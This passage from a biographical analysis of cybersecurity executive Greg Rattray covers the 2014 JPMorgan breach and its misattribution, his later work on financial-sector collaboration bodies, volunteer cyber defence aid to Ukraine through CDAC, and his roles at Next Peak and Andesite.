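The hackers turned out to be working for a stock fraud. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Sealed Superseding Indictment*, made public in November 2015, accused Gery Shalon, an Israeli, of running it with Joshua Aaron, an American, and Ziv Orenstein, another Israeli. Members of the group bought nearly all the tradable shares of an obscure company and pushed up the price through prearranged trades. They then sent out up to millions of emails a day praising the stock, and sold when outsiders bought. When one hacker asked whether buying stocks was really popular in America, Shalon compared it to drinking vodka in Russia.

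Such a scheme needs a long list of people who might buy shares, and bank and brokerage customers are ideal. Shalon wanted the contact details that had seemed of little value to a thief. The other clues also had criminal explanations. The hacker usually installed software that let him return to a victim's network for months and refresh the stolen data. He and Shalon had discussed searching managers' email at one broker for inside information, which could explain an interest in machines that held no card numbers. They also destroyed evidence after investigators detected the hacking.

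A rented server in Egypt linked the group to the JPMorgan breach. Shalon's associates had used it for years under one of their regular aliases, and prosecutors said they used it to attack the bank between June and August 2014. They cancelled the rental the day after the breach became widely known.

The hacker, whom the indictment did not name, was a Russian called Andrei Tyurin. Police in Georgia arrested him at Tbilisi airport in December 2017, and Georgia extradited him to New York the following September, although Russia wanted him too. He pleaded guilty in 2019, and in January 2021 a judge sentenced him to 12 years in prison and ordered him to give up more than $19 million. The U.S. Attorney's Office's *Russian Hacker Sentenced to 12 Years in Prison* describes him as hacking from his home in Moscow at Shalon's direction. His lawyers presented him as a hired gun rather than the architect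 of the scheme, according to Bloomberg's *Russian in Massive JPMorgan Data Hack Sentenced to 12 Years*, but did not suggest that a government had hired him.

Some evidence supports Rattray. Fortune's *Mystery JPMorgan Hacker Is in U.S. Hands. What Does He Know?* (2018), another Bloomberg story, cites a single unnamed person who said that American spy agencies suspected Russian intelligence had tried to recruit Tyurin, and gave the FBI evidence of this. Tyurin also seemed to have explored the bank's systems more widely than the stock scheme required. But the same person said that the FBI still considered the hack strictly criminal, and trying to recruit a hacker is not the same as ordering a particular theft. Tyurin's guilty plea meant that no trial tested the evidence against him. Shalon, who was reportedly cooperating with the authorities, had left for Israel by 2023, according to his father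 in Bloomberg Law's *Mastermind in JPMorgan Hack Left US for Israel, His Father Says* (2023). More evidence could emerge, but on what is public, Rattray was wrong about who was behind the breach.

The mistake was understandable but odd for him, because his 2001 book separated strategic attack from theft by the attacker's purpose, and he knew that attribution was hard. The purpose of this break-in became clear from messages between Shalon and the hacker and from the group's use of the stolen data. Nobody could have determined it from the bank's logs. Persistence was also a poor guide to purpose. This thief kept coming back because fresh contact details were worth money, although defenders had said that thieves leave once they have the cash.

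If the Justice Department had accepted the argument, the bank could have waited longer to tell its customers about the breach. Shalon's group hoped to sell worthless shares to those customers, and a warning might have made them more suspicious.

### Responsibility for the breach, and a new job

Most of the bank's weaknesses predated Rattray. Tom Kellermann, of the security company Trend Micro, told Bloomberg that the breach was "a legacy issue", and that a new security chief would first have to take stock of his people and controls. He had a good case, because the hackers had their stolen login before Rattray took over, and the bank had thousands of its own programs and hundreds of thousands of computers. An unnamed person said the response was slower because executives who knew those systems had left.

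Rattray was still in charge for most of the time the hackers were inside. JPMorgan also had an expensive system for recording data that left its network, but had given it too little storage to keep all the evidence, according to people familiar with the response. In January 2015, 15 state attorneys general asked how the bank could be sure that the hackers had taken nothing more sensitive. Wexler said that the bank had "a full accounting". Rattray may also have inherited the storage settings, but he and Cummings were responsible for the early conclusion that Russia was behind the attack and for the limits on access to evidence.

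People disagreed about why the two men suspected Russia. Some insiders thought the suspicion was an excuse for the bank's poor security. Brendan Conlon, a former National Security Agency hacker who ran a security firm, blamed the military background of the bank's team: "It's like groupthink." James Lewis, of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, responded to the charge that people with that background see spies everywhere by saying that "spies are everywhere". His reply is a fair general warning but does not help identify a particular intruder. Conlon's explanation fits better with the bank's decision to settle on an attribution while the FBI still had two teams working.

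On 11 June 2015 an internal memo announced that Rattray was no longer CISO. Rohan Amin, formerly of the defence company Lockheed Martin, replaced him, and Rattray became head of global cyber partnerships and government strategy. According to Bloomberg's account, carried by American Banker as *JPM Reassigns Security Chief a Year After Data Breach* and based on the memo and three unnamed people, Rattray would now have a few employees instead of hundreds. Some staff had mocked his term for the weekly agenda, the "battle rhythm", and suppliers had complained about cancelled contracts and late payments.

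The bank declined to comment on the move, so the link between the breach and Rattray's reassignment is an inference. It is plausible, especially since JPMorgan also moved Cummings, to work on housing for veterans in Texas, as SC Magazine reported. But Rattray's new job included building relations with law enforcement, which surprised insiders who thought he had damaged those relations. Bloomberg wrote that many of his contacts in government had praised his handling of the breach, though the only supporter it quoted was Lewis, who said that "Greg usually knows what he's doing."

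His later biographies are more favourable. The Warsaw Security Forum's *Greg Rattay* (the misspelling is the forum's) credits him with driving one of the world's largest corporate programmes to improve cyber defence. He and Cummings oversaw about 1,000 security staff, more than twice as many as Google had, and the bank built a facility near the National Security Agency in Maryland to attract people from the military. But two months before the attack began, JPMorgan had already promised to spend a quarter of a billion dollars a year on security, so the plan predated his one year as CISO.

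### From information sharing to joint action

Nate Freier, of the US Army War College, worried in 2015 that companies were arming themselves for digital conflict because the government could not protect them. "It really is every man for himself," he told Bloomberg. Rattray worked on ways for companies and governments to cooperate until he left the bank in 2019.

Much of this work concerned systemic cyber risk, the risk that one incident disrupts a whole sector. The 2014 breach was huge but not systemic, because payments continued and other banks did not have to respond. An attack could be systemic if it corrupted the records of a bank that holds securities for thousands of other institutions. Those institutions might not know what they owned and could stop trading with one another, even if their own computers were unaffected. In a survey for DTCC's *Systemic risk barometer 2025* (2025), 63%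 of respondents put cyber risk among the top five threats to the financial system, though this figure reflects their concern rather than the likelihood of such an event.

Banks had long shared information about attacks. One bank might tell the others which server an attack came from, and each would decide for itself whether to block it. In operational collaboration, companies and government agencies also plan and act together. They might agree in advance that a bank will trace the money, a network operator will cut off the server and the police will seize it. In a 2021 article for the Atlantic Council, Rattray argued that this would speed up responses and give organisations earlier warning of attacks.

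His biographies say he "established" the concept. He may have done much to popularise the phrase, but no independent source supports the claim as Bejtlich did for "advanced persistent threat". The practice is also older. In 2009, with Rattray's help, internet registries were already using a common list to block the Conficker worm's domain names each day.

### The Financial Systemic Analysis and Resilience Center

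The Financial Systemic Analysis and Resilience Center (FSARC) was the banks' main attempt to put the idea into practice. The chief executives of eight banks, including JPMorgan, Bank of America, Citigroup and Goldman Sachs, came together in 2016 to set it up, according to FS-ISAC (2016). FS-ISAC, the Financial Services Information Sharing and Analysis Center, through which financial firms exchange warnings about threats, launched FSARC that October and at first supplied its infrastructure.

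FSARC had its own members, money and governance. It was meant for firms that the Department of Homeland Security had designated as critical because an attack on them could cause catastrophic damage to the economy or national security. FS-ISAC's chief of staff, John Carlson, explained in CyberScoop's *Big banks form new cyber resilience center* that all eight founders had been notified of this designation earlier in the year, which helped prompt the decision to form FSARC. The founders' security teams would work with the Treasury, Homeland Security and the FBI to study how an attack could spread through financial products and practices, and look for ways to limit the damage. FS-ISAC would pass the results to its thousands of other members.

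This design made sense for secrecy, since banks are more likely to discuss their weaknesses in a small group, but it also meant that smaller banks received the conclusions without taking part in the discussions. It is difficult to judge from outside how well the design worked, because the centre's announcements describe its aims in detail but do not identify an attack that it stopped or a weakness that it fixed.

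The biographies credit Rattray with leading FSARC's establishment, and the Warsaw Security Forum calls him its "first Co-President". But FS-ISAC's announcement names him and Siobhan MacDermott of Bank of America as interim co-presidents, to serve until the centre was fully running. Scott DePasquale became president less than five months later, in March 2017, according to FSARC's *Financial Systemic Analysis & Resilience Center Appoints Scott DePasquale As President* (2017). Chief executives rarely do the detailed work of setting up such a body, so Rattray and MacDermott probably did a good deal of it, and it would be fairer to say that he co-led the effort.

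FSARC continued after Rattray left JPMorgan. In October 2020 FS-ISAC turned it into a separate organisation, the Analysis and Resilience Center for Systemic Risk, and extended it to energy companies (FS-ISAC, *FSARC to become ARC and expand focus on resiliency*, 2020). In a release reprinted by OffshoreSource, the new centre uses Rattray's phrase "operational collaboration" to describe its work between its members, the government and other partners.

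JPMorgan has kept looking for partners outside finance. In February 2026, it and eight other companies, including the telecoms company AT&T, launched the Alliance for Critical Infrastructure when some operators had lost confidence in the federal government, according to ovr.news' *Industry Coalition Forms to Protect US Infrastructure* (2026). Rattray had left the bank years earlier, but the alliance points to a weakness in his idea, which depends on companies trusting the government to do its part.

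### Backups, common rules and a lobby

Sheltered Harbor prepares banks for losing their systems altogether. Participating banks copy essential customer account data every night, in a standard format, to an encrypted vault cut off from their own networks. If an attack destroys a bank's systems and its ordinary backups, the bank can use the vault to restore customers' access to their balances. The vault does not keep intruders out, and it would not have helped in 2014, when the hackers copied data without destroying JPMorgan Chase's records.

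The Financial Sector Cybersecurity Profile gives firms and regulators one common set of questions, based on the US government's general cybersecurity framework. A large bank answers to several regulators, who may ask about the same precaution in different words. With the Profile, the bank can assess itself once and reuse the answers, so its security staff spend less time on forms. Regulators can compare firms more easily, provided that the common questions are demanding enough.

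The Coalition to Reduce Cyber Risk, a group of companies from several industries, makes a similar argument internationally. It urges governments to base their cybersecurity rules on shared international standards, so that multinationals do not face different rules in every country.

Rattray's role in these three is much less clear than his role in FSARC. The Warsaw Security Forum and the Atlantic Council credit him with driving Sheltered Harbor and the Profile, and a biography at the R Street Institute, another Washington think tank, adds the Coalition. "Drove" could mean that he had the idea, or represented JPMorgan on a committee and pushed for progress. All three depended on many firms agreeing to take part, and his job was to win that kind of agreement for the largest American bank. He was probably an influential supporter of all three, but there is too little evidence to call him the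 founder of any.

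## Next Peak, Columbia, assistance to Ukraine and present work

In 2019 Rattray left JPMorgan and founded the consultancy Next Peak with Jim Cummings, his boss at the bank during the 2014 breach. The firm, based in New York and San Antonio, assesses clients' defences, trains their staff and runs exercises. In September 2019 it agreed to work with the much larger management consultancy Oliver Wyman, according to Consulting.us' *Oliver Wyman partners on cybersecurity offering with Next Peak* (2019). Oliver Wyman would contribute strategy and design, while Next Peak would provide people with operational experience. Help Net Security's *Oliver Wyman and Next Peak offer a broader and enhanced range* describes them as a network drawn from industry, law enforcement and the Defense Department.

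The two founders said in the announcement that "securing networks is no longer enough" and that clients also had to be able to recover "when that bad day happens". Within a few years Rattray was making the same argument about Ukraine during the war.

### Columbia and the New York Cyber Task Force

Rattray also has an adjunct post, which usually means part-time, at Columbia University's School of International and Public Affairs (SIPA). His biographies variously give his title as adjunct professor, adjunct senior professor, adjunct senior research professor and adjunct senior researcher. The university's own pages don't make clear which is correct. *Jason Healey*, SIPA's profile of a colleague, includes an April 2023 item that counts Rattray among the "faculty" without giving his title.

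His part in the New York Cyber Task Force, a group of executives, academics and policy specialists convened by the school, is better documented. He has co-chaired it for all three of its reports. For the first, while he was still at JPMorgan, his co-chairs were the school's dean, Merit Janow, and Phil Venables of Goldman Sachs, according to *Defense at Hyperscale* (Healey, 2016). The group wanted to know which past measures had helped defenders most, at the largest scale and the least cost. It called this quality "leverage". An automatic software update is a simple example, because one company's work protects millions of users.

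The New York Cyber Task Force's *Building a Defensible Cyberspace* (2017) argued that people overlook improvements in organisation, such as the first computer emergency response team, in 1988, and the first chief information security officer, in 1995. It also argued that if governments had to regulate, they should start by requiring transparency rather than security. The group thought that defenders could gain the advantage over attackers without a "Cyber Manhattan Project", according to Columbia SIPA's *New York Cyber Task Force*. This was a more hopeful version of a point in Rattray's 2001 book, where he warned against assuming that attack would always be easier than defence.

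The next report, the New York Cyber Task Force's *Enhancing Readiness for National Cyber Defense through Operational Collaboration*, dealt with emergencies. More than 45 experts imagined severe but plausible attacks in 2025 and thought the United States could not cope with them. They proposed a National Cyber Response Network to link federal agencies, states, cities, banks, utilities and technology companies. The government would first decide which crises to prepare for, then work out what each would require and test the members in exercises. Members would have authority, settled in advance, to organise particular responses during a severe attack. Such authority would have helped against the Conficker worm, when some internet registries refused to block domain names without a court order.

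Such a network needs companies to trust the government. The task force examined that trust in *Bridging the Trust Gap*, published in November 2023, looking at the SolarWinds espionage campaign, the ransomware attack on Colonial Pipeline and the government's "Shields Up" warnings before the invasion of Ukraine. Trust had improved considerably over a decade, according to Columbia News' *New York Cyber Task Force Makes Recommendations to Improve Collaboration and Trust*. But companies were unsure how new regulation would affect cooperation, and one standard process did not suit firms of very different sizes. Cooperation also still depended on personal relationships, which agencies cannot create in the middle of a crisis.

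### How the help reached Ukraine

Rattray already had relationships in Kyiv when Russia invaded Ukraine on Thursday, 24 February 2022. During 2021, he and Matthew Murray, a former Commerce Department official, had worked with the non-profit CRDF Global to help Ukraine draft its national cybersecurity strategy. Rattray told the podcast *Click Here*, in a story carried by the public radio programme The World, that he began phoning potential volunteers the Monday after the invasion.

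The result was the Cyber Defense Assistance Collaborative (CDAC), a volunteer group of mainly Western security companies and organisations. Early members included Mandiant, Palo Alto Networks, Recorded Future and Next Peak. They agreed to give only defensive help, which made companies more willing to join.

Murray and Ukraine's National Cyber Security Coordination Center set up a trusted channel for requests, according to CRDF Global (2022). A ministry or power company that needed help could go through a Ukrainian coordinating body, which passed the request to CDAC. The volunteers worked out what the organisation needed and discussed it in calls several times a week. A company with a suitable product then dealt directly with the Ukrainians who would use it. Each company remained responsible for following export rules for its own technology.

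In *The Cyber Defense Assistance Imperative*, a 2023 paper for the Aspen Institute, Rattray, Brown and Moore describe four kinds of help. Companies shared intelligence on Russian hackers, gave away software licences, provided services such as responding to break-ins, and advised senior officials. Much of the early intelligence came from attack surface monitoring, which is scanning an organisation's internet-facing systems from outside for weak points, as an attacker would.

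The help given to Naftogaz, the state oil and gas company, shows why software alone was not enough. A few weeks into the war, Mandiant offered to search the company's network for intruders, free of charge. Its specialists found hackers moving around inside the network and shut them out. But programs that erase hard drives kept reappearing, and passwords continued to go missing.

The specialists eventually realised that Russian troops were capturing Naftogaz's buildings and plugging their own equipment into the network. Naftogaz began to disconnect offices that were about to fall, and told employees to phone in if soldiers overran their town. After that the mysterious attacks stopped, according to Mandiant's Ron Bushar. (*Click Here* belongs to Recorded Future, a member of CDAC, although it is editorially independent.)

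The companies paid for their own products and staff time. At first Rattray and a few teammates coordinated the assistance, but they soon had more requests than they could handle. Craig Newmark Philanthropies, the foundation of Craigslist's founder, was willing to fund a proper coordination hub but could only give the money to an established non-profit. CRDF Global took on that role in November 2022, though the announcement did not include the amount. Three months later Rattray and his co-authors wrote that Ukrainians were still asking for more help than CDAC could organise.

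### Thirty million dollars, or forty

In *Cyber Defense Assistance and Ukraine*, a second Aspen paper, published in March 2025, Rattray and Lee wrote that CDAC's aid had passed $40 million by October 2024. Rattray's biographies give an older figure of more than $30 million. CDAC's internal records showed 32 companies helping 25 Ukrainian organisations, with over 2,600 instances of security tools and more than 1,600 training credits or sessions.

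The US government gave more than $82 million in cyber assistance over roughly the same period, so CDAC's contribution was substantial. But the two sums are hard to compare, because a donated licence is presumably valued at close to what the company would have charged, while an extra copy of a program costs its maker very little. The aid may also have been quite concentrated. Recorded Future alone valued its help to Ukraine at over $10 million by the end of 2023 and another $13 million in 2024. If most of that is in CDAC's total, one company supplied around half of it.

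Neither figure measures what the aid achieved. CDAC's counts of licences and training sessions have the same weakness that Rattray criticised in the bomber commanders' statistics, and he seems aware of it. In 2024 CDAC worked with graduate students at Columbia on a way to measure results, and Columbia SIPA (2024) acknowledged that after two years of aid, the question of its effectiveness was still open. According to Cybil Portal's *Assessing the Effectiveness of Cyber Defense Assistance*, CDAC's meetings with governments and companies suggested that nobody had "a deep understanding" of how to answer it.

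The students' framework covers operational success, efficiency, strategic planning, friction and sustainability, and applies them at different points in a conflict. It requires data, but Rattray and Lee write that companies are often reluctant to disclose what they gave and that the Ukrainians are too busy to report what effect it had. CDAC's project to track aid had no funding and collected information haphazardly.

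### How much of Ukraine's success was due to outsiders

Russian hackers did much less damage than many people expected. In 2023 Rattray and his co-authors were confident about one reason: "Cyber defense assistance in Ukraine is working." They were not neutral, since Rattray had founded CDAC and his co-author Geoff Brown was a vice president at Recorded Future.

Independent researchers have been more cautious. Beecroft (2022), in *Evaluating the International Support to Ukrainian Cyber Defense*, a Carnegie Endowment study, found experts divided on almost every aspect of the cyber campaign. Some thought Russia had prepared badly, or wanted to keep Ukrainian networks running so that it could spy on them. Others thought hacking is less useful in war than people had assumed. Beecroft nonetheless concluded that foreign help let Ukraine respond to attacks on a much greater scale than it could have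 alone. His interviewees came mostly from the companies and governments giving the help, which may have made his conclusion more favorable.

Beecroft also gives much of the credit to Amazon, Cloudflare, Google and Microsoft, which could move government data abroad and automatically protect enormous numbers of users. Rattray and Lee describe Microsoft's and Cloudflare's work as taking place outside CDAC, so even if foreign companies made a decisive difference, CDAC may not have.

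Brooks's *What America Learned from Cyber War in Ukraine*, a Wilson Center study written about two years into the war, looks mainly at American help before the invasion. She considers it unclear how much difference that help made, and everyone she interviewed agreed that Ukrainians had done the vast majority of the work on their own systems. She calls CDAC one of the most significant partnerships that companies formed, though her description of its work comes from its own representatives.

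CDAC probably did useful work for particular organisations, such as Naftogaz, but there is not enough evidence to say that it changed the course of the war in cyberspace.

### Resilience and the Kyivstar attack

The main lesson Rattray draws from Ukraine is that organisations should put more effort into resilience, the ability to keep working during an attack and recover quickly after it. He argued on the podcast *Cyber Focus* that even a strong security team cannot promise to stop every serious attack, so a company should judge itself by how well it copes when one succeeds. He thinks resilience is "under-thought, under-exercised [and] under-invested in" because security strategies still lean towards prevention. Kauffman summarises the interview in *Ukraine's cyber defense shows why resilience may matter more than prevention*.

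His main example is Kyivstar, Ukraine's largest telecom company. On 12 December 2023, hackers wrecked so much of its infrastructure that Rattray expected it to be down for weeks, but he said it was back online in two days. That is roughly right for the first stage of the recovery, but the whole recovery took longer. Kyivstar began restoring calls the day after the attack and did not announce that all its services were back until 20 December. Eight days is still impressive for a company that had lost much of its core network, but it is a long time to have unreliable phones during a war.

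The government's own data is a better example. Before the invasion, Ukrainian law prohibited moving sensitive government data to servers abroad. Parliament changed the law once the war began, and Microsoft and Amazon helped move the data. Brooks writes that within days, Russian fire destroyed one of the main servers in Ukraine that had held government data. No firewall could have prevented that, but the copies in other countries limited the damage.

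But some of Rattray's other evidence supports prevention. He says Russian hackers did poorly partly because security companies shared so much intelligence that the hackers had to work in a "brightly illuminated cyberspace". This sharing helps defenders catch intruders before they do damage, rather than recover afterwards. In Beecroft's most striking success, also a case of prevention, defenders stopped malware called Industroyer2 before it could disrupt the electricity grid. Hackers had been inside Kyivstar for months, so earlier detection might have prevented the attack there.

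Resilience also helps little against espionage. Rebuilding servers would not have let JPMorgan take back the customer details that hackers copied in 2014. Beecroft warned that Russia might be collecting valuable intelligence in Ukraine through break-ins that nobody had noticed. Rattray's argument is strongest for organisations that mainly fear interruption, such as power and telecom companies, and weakest for those that mainly need to protect secrets. His argument also concerns where to spend additional money, but he has not published figures showing how much to shift to resilience.

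### Whether volunteer help lasts

By early 2025 CDAC's companies were mostly maintaining existing support, and new requests had "diminished significantly". Rattray and Lee attribute this partly to Ukraine's success and a belief that Russian hackers were ineffective, but also to donor fatigue and a lack of money. Licences and training that companies had meant as one-off gifts needed renewing as the war went on. Ukrainian organisations sometimes gave different donors conflicting lists of requests, and frequent changes of leadership made donors hesitate.

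Many of the recommendations in the two Aspen papers follow from these problems. The 2023 paper advised donors and recipients to build trust early, line up companies in advance and agree on priorities. Two years later, Rattray and Lee wanted the country receiving aid to draw up a single ranked list of needs, and governments to provide long-term funding, with separate budgets for building a country's capacity before a war, helping it fight off attacks during one, and rebuilding its systems afterwards. They also recommended starting joint exercises before any fighting begins and developing better tools for spotting attacks.

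The advice on funding fits awkwardly with Rattray's argument on *Cyber Focus* that governments should set limits and support private companies rather than direct every action, because companies own most of the networks and have most of the expertise. A government that pays for years of aid will want a say in how it is used. But relying on companies is also risky. Brooks points to the Ukrainian army's dependence on Starlink, the satellite internet service controlled by Elon Musk, who at one point threatened to cut off access because he was not being paid.

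Governments have since taken on more of the work, though slowly. In December 2023, nearly two years into the war, ten Western countries and Ukraine set up the Tallinn Mechanism to coordinate civilian cyber aid. It now has more than 25 projects under way or finished, according to the National Security and Defense Council of Ukraine. In 2026 Ukraine also gained access to the European Union's Cybersecurity Reserve, which provides help during large attacks, according to FDD (2026), a Washington think tank. In 2022, trust between people in the field had made up for missing regulations, according to *Ukraine's Cyber Defence Evolution* (2026), a policy brief from CCDCOE, a NATO-accredited research centre. That trust helped in an emergency, but it is hard to pass on when the people change.

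It is also unclear whether the model would work elsewhere. Beecroft's interviewees generally saw Ukraine as an exceptional case. Rattray and his co-authors conceded in 2023 that finding volunteers had been fairly easy because Russia was plainly the aggressor and some of the companies did little business there.

Taiwan would be a harder test because many American companies have large interests in China. Rattray and Lee reply that many Western technology and security companies, including those in CDAC, have already cut most of their ties with China, and many are helping Taiwan. This is reassuring about CDAC's members, but less so about the big technology companies whose help mattered in Ukraine. Taiwan is also an island, so a blockade could keep out replacement equipment of the kind that entered Ukraine by road from Poland. Moving data abroad helps only if people can still reach it.

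Taiwan has the advantage of time. *Improving Cyber Defense Assistance to Meet the Challenges in Taiwan* (2026), a student paper from Columbia SIPA, points out that CDAC could build the necessary arrangements there before any war, which it could not do in Ukraine.

### Present posts and views on AI

In November 2025, an event notice from the Washington think tank CSIS, *How Can Ukraine Win the Cyber War?*, listed Rattray as partner and co-founder of Next Peak, executive director of CDAC and chief strategy officer of Andesite. An undated Oliver Wyman profile describes him as a senior advisor to the firm, a Next Peak partner and an adjunct professor at Columbia. An undated Aspen Digital page lists him as a member of the Aspen Institute's US Cybersecurity Group and an adviser to the cyber practice of Red Cell Partners, an investment firm. Andesite's biography also lists him as a member of Aspen's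 global cyber group.

It is uncertain whether he still works at Andesite. Andesite's website lists him as chief strategy officer, but his Oliver Wyman profile does not mention the company. Neither page is dated, so it is hard to tell which is newer. The Oliver Wyman profile also leaves out CDAC and the Aspen groups, so the absence of Andesite is only weak evidence that he has left.

Two former CIA officers, Brian Carbaugh and William MacMillan, launched Andesite. SiliconANGLE's *Andesite aims to counter AI-driven threats with human-centered security* (2025) described the company as two years old in September 2025. Andesite sells AI tools to security operations centres, the teams that watch an organisation's networks for signs of attack. An analyst there may face thousands of alerts, with the evidence for each scattered across several systems. Andesite's software gathers that evidence, carries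 out parts of the investigation and digests reports on new threats. The company says this takes minutes and leaves the important decisions to people.

Rattray has made few public statements on AI under his own name. The clearest is in Andesite (2026), a January collection of individually signed predictions. He expected security teams to turn to AI to respond faster and keep up with a growing number of attacks, and thought it would also help organisations manage their technology, controls and spending. But he predicted that concerns about AI and "model risk management" would make it hard to deploy quickly and widely. Banks use that term for checking that a model is reliable before they depend on it, so one might expect this caution from a former bank security chief. In the same collection, Andesite's chief technology officer, Alex Thaman, made the firmer prediction that people will not trust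 AI systems to act alone in most cases.
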